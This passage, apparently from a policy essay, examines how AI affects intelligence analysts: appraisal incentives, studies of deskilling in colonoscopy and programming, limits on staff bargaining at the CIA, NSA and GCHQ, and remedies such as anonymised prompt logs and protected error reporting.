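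He calls these "selection effects", and a hypothetical office shows how they could work. A quick analyst writes ten papers a month, of which eight are right. A careful one writes five, of which 4.5 are right on average. The platform shows the number of papers and readers the same day, but errors come to light a year later, if ever. So the quick analyst gets promoted and trains new recruits to work the same way.

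The quick analyst may deserve more credit than the careful one. If each right paper adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts c, the quick analyst, with 8 right and 2 wrong, contributes 8 − 2c. The careful analyst, who averages 4.5 right and 0.5 wrong, contributes 4.5 − 0.5c. The quick analyst therefore contributes more as long as c is below about 2.3. That could easily hold for daily shipping updates, where a mistake does little harm and somebody corrects it the next morning. It is unlikely to hold for a judgement that a country won't invade. The real defect is that the platform's figures don't distinguish between these cases.

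AI can help analysts write more papers or work more carefully. It produces fluent text quickly, so analysts can write many more papers than before. It can also take over formatting and searching, which leaves more time for careful analysis. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that trusted judgement and validation become more valuable as information moves faster. That may be true for readers, but analysts may not benefit from working carefully if their agency still judges them by the number of papers they write.

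Edmondson argues from experience and does not measure the effect. He proposes that analysts choose their "posture" explicitly. In the border case, the analyst could mark a note as either a two-hour reading of new reports or a considered judgement, and her manager could then hold it to a suitable standard. Marking notes this way would take almost no effort, and a year later the agency could get the missing evidence by comparing the error rates of the two kinds of note.

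### Whether AI weakens analysts' skills

Experienced analysts might lose skills they no longer use, and new ones might never acquire them. No public experiments have tested either effect in intelligence analysts, so the evidence comes from other work.

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises this study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or the time of year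 could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
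|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their score afterwards was also higher, but almost all of that improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and other factors, so it is little evidence that the doctors learned from using the AI.

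The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, which measured adenomas, the figure was 0.69, with a margin from 0.53 to 0.89. The ranges overlap, so the data fit a moderate loss in both countries, but they also fit no loss in Norway. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors who trained with AI did better later, but it covers only six doctors, so a single gifted trainee could produce that result.

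Experiments with programmers give clearer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to do two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o. That model is well behind current ones, but it could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, puts the average scores at 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI was not significantly faster.

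The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong. Among those with AI, the results depended heavily on how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
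| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own method, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn. Still, the results in the table make it doubtful that every way of using AI harms learning.

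Other recent studies are consistent with these findings. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help on request, then without it again. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were generally associated with slower improvement, but not among programmers linked to elite contests, where AI is forbidden. The study's explanation is that such contests select people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

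Juniors may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning through AI was faster but shallower. Twelve said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to do basic things, though they still asked about the project's conventions, the business and the overall design. This lends some support to the worry, raised in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), that junior analysts will miss out on talking to mentors, but the questions the developers still asked are arguably the better ones to ask a mentor.

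How much of this applies to junior analysts depends on the task. Looking for vehicles in satellite photographs is similar to looking for polyps on a screen, so the medical studies are a fair but limited guide to imagery work. Writing assessments is more like programming, but the feedback is very different. Programmers see their mistakes when the program fails, and the group without AI learned from those failures. A junior analyst who reads too much into a report about fuel gets no error message and learns instead from the supervisor who crosses the sentence out. If the supervisor still reads her drafts closely and explains the changes, she may learn nearly as much with AI as without it, but she could learn much less if the AI polishes the drafts so well that he stops commenting.

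Newer AI probably makes skill loss worse. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that do the whole task, because composing a question at least makes people think about the problem. Some skills, such as formatting footnotes by hand, are not worth keeping, but an agency does need people who can spot a false claim in a fluent draft and carry on when a model becomes unavailable, as Mythos 5 did for some NSA analysts.

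An agency could easily miss a decline in its staff's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that organisations can see how people use the skills they have, but not whether new people are developing any. It does not claim that AI has already damaged learning on a large scale. The decline could also be too gradual to notice. Suppose experienced reviewers catch 60% of serious errors in AI drafts, recruits who learned the job with AI catch 50%, and recruits replace a tenth of the staff each year. The average catch rate would fall by one point in the first year, to 59%, and by less each year after that. After ten years, recruits would make up about 65% of the staff and the rate would be 53.5%.

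### Who sets the rules

In many workplaces, employees could negotiate over monitoring and appraisal. A 1978 law gave American federal employees the right to bargain collectively, but it excludes the CIA and the NSA by name and lets the president exclude other agencies on national security grounds. Managers at the CIA and the NSA therefore don't have to bargain with a union over what the triage system records or who may look at it.

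In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, after strikes there. It offered staff £1,000 each for giving up their rights, and GCHQ eventually dismissed 14 people who refused. Ministers had not consulted staff about the ban, but the country's highest court accepted the government's national security argument. Tony Blair's government lifted the ban in 1997. GCHQ staff can now raise AI monitoring through a union, but it isn't public whether they have.

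American analysts can complain to an ombudsman, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. These bodies mostly act after something has gone wrong, whereas bargaining can settle who sees a log before logging begins. Analysts also have some informal power because they can leave. SCSP and ASPI want the American and Australian agencies to recruit highly trained digital talent and retrain existing staff. People with those skills can usually find work where nobody logs their hypotheses, or where the pay is high enough to make up for the logging.

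### Remedies

Keeping AI logs out of appraisals would address analysts' most immediate fear, that the logs will be used to judge them. The triage software and the security office would still receive the logs, but managers would judge analysts by their finished work, as they did before. Managers would lose a way of finding out which analysts never open contrary evidence, though a supervisor who asks about alternative explanations should notice this anyway.

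Such a rule is only a promise. Where staff can't bargain, the next director can withdraw it and will still have the old logs. Deleting them after a few months would be safer for the analyst, but agencies need to keep prompts so that others can check the answers. An agency could file the prompts with the assessment under a number instead of a name. A separate office would keep the list matching numbers to names, and would release a name only for a security inquiry. Colleagues in a three-person team covering one country would guess the name at once, but the arrangement would still stop anyone from searching ten years of prompts by author.

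Credit for reused work would help the linguist who reported the dialect error. If fifty people benefit from her correction, her appraisal could show it. But a simple count of reuse would be a bad measure. An analyst who writes about a closely held compartment may have six cleared readers, while a colleague who writes about oil prices has 3,000. AI would distort the count further, since a retrieval system might cite one convenient summary 500 times in a week without anyone learning anything from it. Analysts would soon start writing whatever the system tends to retrieve. A small panel would judge better by reviewing a few contributions that each analyst nominates and asking the people who used them what difference they made. That takes senior people's time, so it suits promotion decisions better than annual reviews.

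Protected error reporting has long worked in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that lets American pilots report their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An analyst who passed on a model's wrong translation could report it on the same terms, and the agency could learn about the model's weakness before it misled someone else.

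Even a modest increase in analysts' willingness to report errors would make an agency much more likely to hear about them. If 20 analysts come across the same error and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the agency has a 33% chance of hearing about it. At 10% each, the chance is 88%. The agency would still need random checks to measure how common an error is, because people report what strikes them. It would also need people outside the analysts' chain of command to run the reporting system. After the events of 2025 and 2026, many analysts would doubt a promise of protection that their own director could cancel.

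Practice without AI takes the most time of the four, and the evidence for it is indirect. Half a day a week would take a tenth of a junior analyst's time. She might also use AI during the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. People who don't see the point of an exercise will look for ways to avoid it, especially when they have a deadline that afternoon.

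A cheaper option is to change how junior analysts use the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed over less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback that made them reflect on it. An agency could set its software to ask a new analyst for her own explanation before giving one, and let her turn this off after a year or two. She may not learn more this way, so the agency would still need to test her occasionally without AI.

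Old cases would make good tests for analysts who work with AI, because the outcomes are already known. A junior analyst could get the reports that were available before a half-forgotten border crisis, along with an AI draft containing five planted errors, and have a morning to find the errors and write her own judgement. Her supervisor could review the result with her that afternoon, much sooner than she would learn whether she was right about a current case.
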